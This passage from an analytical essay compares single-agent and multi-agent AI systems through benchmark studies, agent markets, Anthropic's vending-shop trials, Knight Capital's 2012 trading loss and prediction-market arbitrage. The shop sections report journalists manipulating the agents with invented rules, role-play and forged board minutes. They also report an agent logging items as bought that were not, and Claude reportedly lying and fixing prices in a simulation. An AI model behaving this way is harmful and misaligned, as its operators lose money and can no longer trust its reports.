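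Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents each attempt the task alone, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents read one another's work and debate until they reach a consensus.
- Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, which divides the task and checks what comes back.
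- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the agents can also talk to one another.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). All five designs used the same instructions and tools. A single agent got more rounds than each member of a team, to keep the amount of computing equal. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

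| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | a junior analyst's questions | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench | office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
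| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Across all the benchmarks and designs, the teams performed 0.3% worse on average than a single agent. That average is of little use to a builder, because results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss. On the finance questions, one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall takes three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and craft the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and only the third did anything necessary. The messages between them used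 computing that the task needed.

The small gaps in the table mean little. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues tested each model and design on only 20 tasks, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops improving results once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams will lose their advantage on any given kind of task as models improve, which favours Shah's view. On the two benchmarks with 20 tasks, the threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But decentralised teams did better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent already completed 63% of the tasks. The statistical effect behind the threshold was also no longer firmly established once Kim and colleagues accounted for their data coming from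 only six benchmarks.

Teams can also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The estimated factor was 17.2 for independent agents, whose errors go straight into the joint answer, and 4.4 for centralised teams, whose orchestrator can catch some of them. Task failure rates differed much less, at 63% for independent teams and 53% for single agents. The factor did not predict success once the analysis included their other measures of coordination.

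The same study measured coherence more directly by counting logical contradictions, such as asserting a claim and its opposite. The rate was 12% to 19% at baseline and 9% in centralised teams, so a composite with a checker can be more consistent than one agent working alone. Contradictions between agents made up about 2% of the text in successful runs and 8% in failed ones, though hard tasks may cause both the contradictions and the failures.

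In centralised teams, an orchestrator merges the agents' findings and comes close to deciding the output by itself, so these teams are barely composites in the sense used here. Decentralised teams fit the definition better and did about as well overall, completing 48% of tasks compared with 46% for centralised teams.

### Spending more and spending the same

Vendors charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Kim and colleagues matched their systems on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but they probably left out many of the tokens the agents used to communicate with each other. By their figures, a centralised team had almost the same success rate as a single agent but about a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. It also took 28 turns per task, compared with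 seven for a single agent.

The number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. By contrast, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents when building applications, though total tokens, which the buyer pays for, kept rising.

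Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one of the company's own products, in which a lead agent plans the research, sends subagents to search in parallel and writes up what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

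The comparison did not hold token use equal. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system's 90.2% gain came with nearly four times the tokens of a single agent. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of hard web searches, and it says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

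In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to separate the two by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. The averages below cover four models and two sets of questions. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other, and an aggregator then gives the final answer. In a sequential team, each agent does one step and passes a message to the next.

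| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At higher limits, the single agent did best on average, although its lead over debate had nearly disappeared by 10,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela didn't require the systems to use all the tokens they were allowed, and the teams tended to use more than the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder question set, the sequential team used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent but answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the single agent's 33%.

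Tran and Kiela also offer a proof that a single agent's best possible performance is at least as good as a composite system's. Suppose the chair company's delivery service reads Birch's contract and reports a nine-day wait, leaving out a clause about strikes. The orchestrator can't recover the clause from the report. A single agent that has read the contract could write the same summary for itself and reason from it exactly as the orchestrator does, and it could also use the clause.

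The proof covers only the best possible use of the information, not the difficulty of finding what matters in a long document. Tran and Kiela accept that real models lose track of things, so they tested one on corrupted text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Teams therefore have an advantage when a single agent would be badly confused, which happened in this experiment only after severe damage to the text.

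The two systems often failed on different questions. Of the 1,175 questions in the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison, both answered 265 correctly, the single agent alone answered 124 and the team alone answered 72. Someone who ran both and always knew which to trust would score 39%, six points more than the single agent. That is a reason to keep systems that disagree, if a reliable judge costs less than the extra answers are worth.

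### When the extra tokens pay

Teams gained most on the finance questions. If one attempt by a single agent costs $1 in tokens, a centralised team costs about $3.10, using the ratio from Kim and colleagues' averages over all six benchmarks. The extra $2.10 raises the chance of a correct answer from 34.9% to 63.1%, so the team is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than 2.10 ÷ 0.282, or about $7.45. A firm that would otherwise pay an analyst for an hour's work should find that worthwhile.

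The firm could instead buy three attempts by a single agent for $3. If each attempt had an independent 34.9% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, more often than the team. But a model that fails a question once may well fail it again for the same reason. The firm would also have to recognise the correct answer among the three, and if it can't, the team is the better purchase.

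On Workbench, a decentralised team costs about $2.90 and raises success by 3.5 points, so a completed task would have to be worth more than $54 to justify the team's extra cost. In PlanCraft, a team is not worthwhile at any task value, because it costs more and fails more often than a single agent. Direct competition would therefore remove multi-agent systems from some kinds of work but not others.

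### Agents that buy and bargain

The tests so far score answers to set tasks, but in a market a system's result also depends on what other systems do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, simulates a market in which assistant agents buy meals or building work for customers from agents that represent businesses. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and live music. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing.

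For example, if the items cost $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $17 is $23 better off. If the assistant accepts a $22 offer that also meets the requirements, the customer is $18 better off. If it pays $17 to a restaurant without live music, the customer is $17 worse off.

When Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the three best-matching businesses, both came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Customers gained less when the assistants had to search for businesses themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw.

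All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good offer. An assistant that buys from whichever restaurant answers first is inconsistent in a limited sense, because its choice between the same offers changes with their order, much as reversing a pair of stories changed the models' moral rankings. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, since it buys only once. Most of the loss came from a lack of skill, as the assistants searched poorly and failed to compare offers. Bansal and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to agents' mistakes and not to misaligned incentives, because they had instructed every assistant to serve its customer.

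The bias also affects which sellers would survive. A business whose three services confer before making an offer would lose to one that replies at once, no matter how consistent either one is. Competition for such buyers would therefore reward speed long before coherence.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining between one buyer and one seller over real cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price. To measure the disadvantage of using a weaker model, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong bargainer and replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. They compared the pairings on 39 sales that every pairing completed.

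Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The percentage effect on profit is larger. A dealer who buys a car for $24,000 and would have sold it for $30,000 loses nearly half the profit if the price falls by 9.5%, the average drop for weak sellers. The average sale was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect home sales.

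These losses came from lower skill. Each side was a single model with one aim, and larger Qwen models bargained better in both roles. But some agents also broke their instructions, which is closer to inconsistency. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases and exceeded its budget in 11.8%, when refusing the deal would have better served the goal it was given. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 0.5% and 1.7% of cases, respectively.

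Better bargainers did not always stay within their limits more reliably. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall but exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 0.4% of the time, perhaps partly because it closed few deals.

Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, although Zhu and colleagues had told every buyer to get the lowest possible price. Part of that gap may arise because buyers with little money can only close deals at low prices. But with generous budgets, several models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had. The seller could profit from this just by learning the buyer's budget, without a cycle of trades.

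### Conflict with skill held fixed

None of these studies varies how far the components' goals conflict while keeping their skill the same. Kim and colleagues varied skill by mixing stronger and weaker models in 13 configurations, but the agents still shared one aim. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model, and decentralised mixtures scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

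Tran and Kiela came closer to testing conflict with designs in which agents criticise one another. Debate beat the more cooperative sequential team at every token budget, and a team that included a sceptic beat the sequential team at budgets of 1,000 tokens or more. This somewhat supports Drexler's idea of having one service propose and another criticise. However, the designs also differed in how they divided the work, and the critics shared the other agents' goal of finding the right answer.

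An experiment on the chair company's system could isolate the effect of conflict between its services. Researchers would run all three services on the same model, with the same information and token budget, and change only the weight each service gives the others' criteria. Each service would score an offer using the company's full rate for its own criterion and a fraction w of the company's rates for the other two. At w = 0 the services conflict as much as they do now, and at w = 1 they all use the company's $10 and $2 trade-offs.

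In the invented figures for the three suppliers, the circle depends on the delivery service preferring Alder to Birch. Alder's chairs arrive four days sooner, which is worth $8. They are also $10 cheaper but three quality points worse, so Birch is worth $20 more on price and quality together. The delivery service therefore changes its vote when 20w exceeds 8, which happens when w is above 0.4. Birch then beats both rivals, and the money pump no longer works. At w = 0.5 the services still disagree, since the delivery service ranks Cedar first, but their joint choices follow the company's ranking. If real services behaved like this, builders could stop the losses well before the services shared a goal.

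The researchers would also have to check that the services judged prices, quality and waiting times equally well at every value of w, because a long or awkward instruction can make a model worse at its job. They would need to test many sets of suppliers, since most sets produce no cycle. They would also need to compare the services with a single agent that used the company's rates and had the same total budget. Running each version with and without a broker would show how much of the loss was waste and how much was exploitation.

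### Fewer agents or a shared goal

The drawbacks of teams in these comparisons come from splitting the work. The agents already shared an objective, so to remove these drawbacks a builder would have to use fewer agents or have them exchange fewer messages. For the chair company, that might mean giving all three jobs to a single agent, which would then need some way to weigh price against quality and delivery. This would end the conflict between the services, even if nobody had intended it to. But the company could equally merge the price and delivery services and keep a separate quality critic, and the comparisons give no reason to expect one choice over the other.

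Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of market share, because these benchmarks count correct answers, while buyers may pay for speed as well. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, an advantage of multi-agent systems that accuracy scores don't measure. The company offers its research system to customers despite the cost of the tokens it uses, and says that such systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to cover that cost.

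Most benchmarks also start each task afresh, and the agents in Bansal and colleagues' market did not learn from earlier trades. Rivals in these tests therefore cannot learn a system's habits and exploit them later.

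## Deployed automated systems that lost money, and how they were repaired

Customers of a real shop can learn the habits of the system running it, and Anthropic's employees did so within about a month when one of the company's models sold them snacks. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a small refrigerator, some baskets and a checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

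The first version of the system in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, was a single agent, so conflict between components can't explain its losses. But its instructions to make a profit conflicted with its training as a helpful assistant. Anthropic suspected that this training made the agent far too willing to grant customers' requests. The repairs that followed bear on step 4 of the argument, in which builders respond to losses by giving the whole system one objective.

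### How customers got below-cost prices

The trend that lost the shop the most money began when an employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Other employees wanted metal cubes too, and the agent began taking orders. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it sold potentially high-margin items for less than it had paid. The steepest fall in Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value came when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and then sold them at a loss. Anthropic's text gives no total for the loss.

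Employees also asked for discounts. The agent issued numerous codes and let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic's staff 25% off. One employee pointed out that staff made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount was close to a general 25% price cut. After that conversation the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

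Customers could profit from these reversals just by asking again, without a money pump. The agent also passed up gains. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. Nobody took money from the shop that time, but the agent fell short of Petersen's stronger standard by passing up a sure gain.

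### Tools, procedures and a manager

Andon Labs and Anthropic described their repairs in a second *Project Vend* report (Anthropic, December 2025). They moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave the agent a database of customers and orders, a browser for checking suppliers' prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They also let it create payment links, so it could collect payment before ordering. Finally, they required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and the delivery times it quoted got longer, and Anthropic counted this check among the most effective changes.

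These repairs to the shop's tools and procedures are patches. Requiring the agent to look up an item's cost before quoting a price prevents one kind of loss, as the memory rule stopped the broker in the chair example, but it doesn't make the agent less eager to please its customers.

In its first report, Anthropic suggested a repair that comes closer to unification: developers might eventually train a model to run businesses, rewarding sound decisions and discouraging sales of metal at a loss. Such training would change the trade-offs the model makes everywhere, including in situations that no procedure covers. In phase two, Anthropic relied on tools, instructions and newer general-purpose models instead of training a shopkeeper model. As the phase went on, the weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

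The builders also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to manage the first. It set sales targets, and it wrote in one message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin. Under that rule, an item that cost $10 would have to sell for at least $20, so the old staff discount, which would cut the price to $15, would break it. If the manager had enforced the rule, its aim would have decided what the shop charged, and the system would have been unified by one part taking control.

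The manager did not enforce it. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of a sale. As an invented example, suppose the shop granted 100 discounts of $2.50 and 10 refunds of $10 each month before the change, and 20 discounts and 30 refunds after it. It would save $200 on discounts and pay $200 more in refunds, so it would lose the same total as before. Anthropic thought the shop might have begun to make money in spite of its manager.

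In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund described how the manager gave way to the shopkeeper. The manager would begin by insisting on margins. The shopkeeper would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, the manager would allow an exception, and after enough messages the two held the same view. Backlund's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, hypothesized that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that when they talked to each other for hours, their own messages crowded out outside information and their original instructions lost influence. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits Anthropic's observation that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

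The two components converged on the single aim of pleasing customers, but market pressure did not cause this. According to step 5 of the argument, systems converge because divided ones lose money. Here the division was supposed to save money, and it gradually disappeared as the components talked to each other. This weakens the case for keeping AI systems safe by having one component check another, because a checker with different instructions but the same underlying model may come to agree with the component it checks.

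The manager also missed errors that a person caught. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, and the manager drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price moved, one side would pay the other the difference. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered branded clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic judged it more successful than the manager, and thought this was partly because the clear separation of roles let the original shopkeeper concentrate on food and drinks. In this case, the builders improved the system by dividing it further. According to Backlund, Andon Labs also split the shopkeeper into several parallel copies, so that each could follow its own conversations while sharing some memory with the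 others.

### How long the repairs took

The first trial ran for about a month in spring 2025, and by December Anthropic could show that loss-making weeks had mostly stopped, so the repair took between six and nine months. Petersson, who runs the company that built the machine, gave a similar estimate in Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune report, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. He said the machine had been doing so well after six months that it was becoming boring, and that after a year he doubted people could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support the claim.

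The builders changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents over the same months, so it is hard to tell which change worked. Anthropic also reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which reduced the losses without any repair. Someone who exploits a shop for money rather than amusement has no such reason to stop, so the trial gives little evidence of how the repaired shop would have fared against a professional.

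### The same shop in a newsroom

Both versions of the shop got new customers at The Wall Street Journal in late 2025. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, wrote an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Her account is independent in that the journalists chose how to attack the system and published what happened, but Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the machine, the software and most of the explanation for its failures.

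The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, the model from the original office trial. It followed its rules while only a few people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent announced that everything would be free for a day. A colleague then told the agent that it was breaking a made-up company rule and had to stop charging, so it set all its prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

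Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, a summary of the Journal's story, says that the agent started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either the limit failed or a person allowed the purchase. The journalists later returned the console, which may be why Slashdot's headline gives a smaller loss than Stern does.

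After a week, Andon Labs installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent. It stopped the free promotion and for a while refused both price cuts and unusual orders. The journalist who had invented the Soviet machine then produced a forged document identifying the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She added forged minutes in which the board suspended the manager's authority to approve spending and halted all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper passed the documents to the manager, which accepted them after the two discussed them, and everything was free again.

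The builders had made price cuts depend on the manager's approval, so the journalist targeted the manager's authority. A shared objective would not have protected the shop, because even an agent that wanted only to follow its owners' wishes would have given away the stock if it believed the minutes. As Bales argued, fraud works even on perfectly coherent agents. To stop this attack, the builders would have needed a way to check documents against a record that customers could not alter. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested instead that the agent lost track of its priorities because its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one it sells.

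A version of the system called Vendo resisted forgery better in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for conference attendees and tried to break it. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, but it could not keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. The remaining weakness was coordinating many tasks, which an outsider would find hard to profit from.

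### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The shops lost at most a few thousand dollars over weeks, and their builders could watch every conversation. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The software contained no AI, and the fault was a botched deployment, so the case shows how quickly an automated system can lose money but not how conflicting goals affect one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the morning in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

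Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, an order router, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until it had traded the full amount. An old part of the router called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it reached the total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

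In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

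If a customer wanted 100 shares, for example, the eighth server would buy 100 and then keep buying, because the part of Knight's system that had recorded the order as complete did not pass that information to the router. Within about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

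Staff could have noticed the problem earlier. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop the orders. The router kept trading while engineers searched for the fault.

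One attempted repair made the problem worse. The engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too, so all eight handled the orders in the same wrong way. Hastily making the parts of a system consistent can spread the worst part's behaviour to the rest.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices on a Monday morning and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these patches as "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring." Knight never asked whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

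The SEC imposed a broader repair after Knight's loss in August 2012. It announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, whether its spending limits could stop orders automatically, and how staff should respond to emergencies. These measures would have stopped many kinds of loss, but they did not change the purpose of any component. By then Knight was no longer independent, because its parent company had combined with GETCO, another trading firm, on 1 July 2013.

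### Whether the repairs moved toward one goal

Most of the repairs in these cases were patches. Builders gave a component information it lacked, or added a check before it acted, then waited for the next problem. These repairs are weak support for step 4, even where the losses were large. Knight, for example, chose three narrow changes after losing $7.5 million in one morning.

Over about a year, the shops moved from a single shopkeeper to systems with more parts, each with a narrower job, and with one part in charge. Andon Labs now runs retail stores and cafés in which a lead agent acts as chief executive, with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. This is closer to the overseer that Ngo predicted than to a set of components that share one objective. The lead agent's authority is imperfect. Backlund recalled a manager telling the shopkeeper not to buy an item because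 the manager would buy it, but the shopkeeper was already completing the purchase.

Changes in the underlying models may matter more than anything the shops' builders did. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said that early models behaved as assistants and got customers whatever they asked for, but that newer models behave differently because they are trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. If these models hold more firmly to an instruction to make a profit, a shop comes closer to acting on one goal because its builders installed a newer model. The founders also said that Claude lied, avoided giving refunds and fixed prices in a simulated contest between vending businesses, so a model that stops giving away stock may become harder on customers in other ways.

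Seven episodes are too few to show how often builders choose one repair or the other, and people wrote about them because something had gone wrong. A firm that gave its components a shared objective and stopped losing money would have no reason to publish a report. Much of the evidence about the shops came from their operators, and the shops were also research projects. Petersson said that Andon Labs chooses what to build next partly by what would be fun, so its choices are a poor guide to what a company under competitive pressure would do. None of the cases involves a rival that exploited a composite system for profit over a long period, which is the evidence most needed to support the argument.

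| Case | Cause | Loss | Time to detection | Repair | Patch or unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, first phase | Agent granted discounts and quoted without checking costs | Net value fell; no total given | Within the month-long trial | Cost records, required price checks, payment before ordering, newer models | Mostly patch; the effect of newer models is unclear |
| Anthropic's shop, manager agent | Manager approved most requests for leniency | Refunds tripled, credits doubled; no total given | Not reported | Stricter instructions | Patch; the manager itself was an attempt at control by one component |
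| Journal's shop, first version | Journalists invented rules and a false identity | More than $1,000 | Within days | Newer model and manager agent, after a week | Attempted control by one component |
| Journal's shop, second version | Journalist forged board papers | No separate figure | Not reported | None before the trial ended | Neither |
| Fortune's trial | Too many requests at once | Lost orders; no sum given | By the night before the conference | Last-minute purchases | Patch |
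| Knight Capital, October 2011 | Desk quoted from test data | Nearly $7.5 million | Not reported | Three narrow changes | Patch |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code left on one server | More than $460 million | Staff saw the positions at the opening; trading ran on for 45 minutes | Outside review of software, limits and emergency procedures | Patch |

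## How fast markets remove inconsistent prices and choices

Anthropic's snack shop took at least six months to stop losing money in most weeks, and many of the people exploiting it were joking. In financial markets, professionals look for inconsistent prices all day and keep the profits. If outside pressure removes inconsistency quickly anywhere, it should do so there, and researchers can time it from the exchanges' records.

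### Linked bets on one exchange

A prediction market is an exchange for tickets that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a ticket's price works as a probability. On Polymarket, one of the largest, each question has a YES ticket and a NO ticket. An election with three candidates has three questions, and because exactly one candidate will win, the three YES tickets together pay $1. If they cost 30, 35 and 25 cents, a trader who buys all three spends 90 cents and receives $1 whoever wins. This is a Dutch book against the market as a whole, although each seller may have coherent beliefs.

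*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) calls this market rebalancing arbitrage, a term it also uses for buying a question's YES and NO tickets for less than $1 together. Its second category, combinatorial arbitrage, uses separate markets whose outcomes depend on each other, such as markets on who wins a state and by what margin.

They studied markets that closed between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025, a period that includes the US presidential election, and estimated that traders made about $39.6 million in profit. Almost all of it came from rebalancing. Combinatorial arbitrage brought in only about $95,000, and the search for it found 13 usable pairs of markets. The most successful account made $2.0 million, and the top ten accounts made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total.

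Saguillo and colleagues did not measure how long the gaps lasted, but they found that 41% of questions offered a profit of at least five cents on the dollar at some point. They also found that traders took only about 1% of the estimated profit on single questions about the election. That estimate assumes a trader could have bought every ticket in existence, so it is a poor guide to how much profit was actually available.

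Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, recounted the same twelve months under stricter rules and found $291,424 of arbitrage. One reason their total is lower is that they left out arbitrage within a single question, which accounted for $10.6 million of the earlier total. They excluded it because Polymarket keeps a single list of orders for each question, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents is also an offer to sell NO at 60. In a week of live data from May 2026, the two sides mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated glitches.

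They were also stricter about timing than Saguillo and colleagues, who had grouped purchases up to about an hour apart. A trader who buys YES at 40 cents and then, half an hour and one news report later, buys NO at 50 cents has secured 10 cents, but risked the news going the other way in between. The larger figure therefore probably includes some ordinary speculation, and the smaller one leaves out slower arbitrageurs. For sets of linked questions alone, the two estimates differ about a hundredfold, so neither is a good measure of the pressure on prices.

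Gebele and colleagues also found that the speed of correction depends on the tools traders have. Suppose candidates A, B and C are running. A NO ticket on A and a NO ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. One dollar in cash plus a YES ticket on C pays the same. Polymarket runs a program that exchanges the two NO tickets for the cash and the YES ticket at any time, so a trader who finds the NO tickets too cheap can buy them, convert them and reuse the money within seconds. No program does the reverse, so a trader who finds the YES tickets too cheap has to buy a YES ticket on every candidate and wait for the election.

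In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes in which the YES side offered a profit after fees, and only 36 on the NO side. They could time 258 episodes in full. The median duration was 16 seconds on the YES side and 8 seconds on the NO side, though only five of the timed episodes were on the NO side. Another 366 episodes lasted at least 50 minutes of the hour observed. Gaps on the same exchange thus tended either to close within seconds or to stay open for most of an hour or longer.

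Traders made about $1.09 million through the conversion program and only about $32,000 by holding full sets until the event. The median profit per conversion fell from roughly $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents in early 2026. This fall is consistent with competition among arbitrageurs, but changes in the mix of markets could also explain it.

Price gaps in sports betting can be brief and offer little profit. A ticket that pays if the favourite wins by at least two points cannot be worth more than one that pays if the favourite wins by any margin, but Polymarket trades the two separately. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked the order lists of 173 basketball games every few seconds and found 290 episodes in which prices broke this rule. Almost all occurred during play, when the median episode lasted 16 seconds. In 77% of the episodes, a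 trader could buy only about 15 tickets on average, for a profit of about 15 cents at the median return of about 1%.

It is also unclear who closed these gaps. The firms that post standing offers change them after every basket, so some of the mispricings would have disappeared even if no arbitrageur had traded. Gebele and colleagues give the same caution about their own episodes.

### The same bet on two exchanges

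Arbitrage works much less well between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% appeared on more than one. Even for the most heavily traded of these, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% apart after trading costs. In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, the gap between prices on Polymarket and Kalshi averaged about three cents on the dollar and at times reached seven, although traders had traded more than $4 billion in the two markets.

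The gap persists because a trader can't immediately exchange a YES ticket from one platform and a NO ticket from another for cash. Suppose YES costs 50 cents on one and NO costs 47 cents on the other. Buying both secures a 3-cent profit on 97 cents, but the trader gets the money only when both platforms settle. The return is excellent if that takes a week, but only about 6% a year if it takes six months, and the money can't be used for anything better in the meantime.

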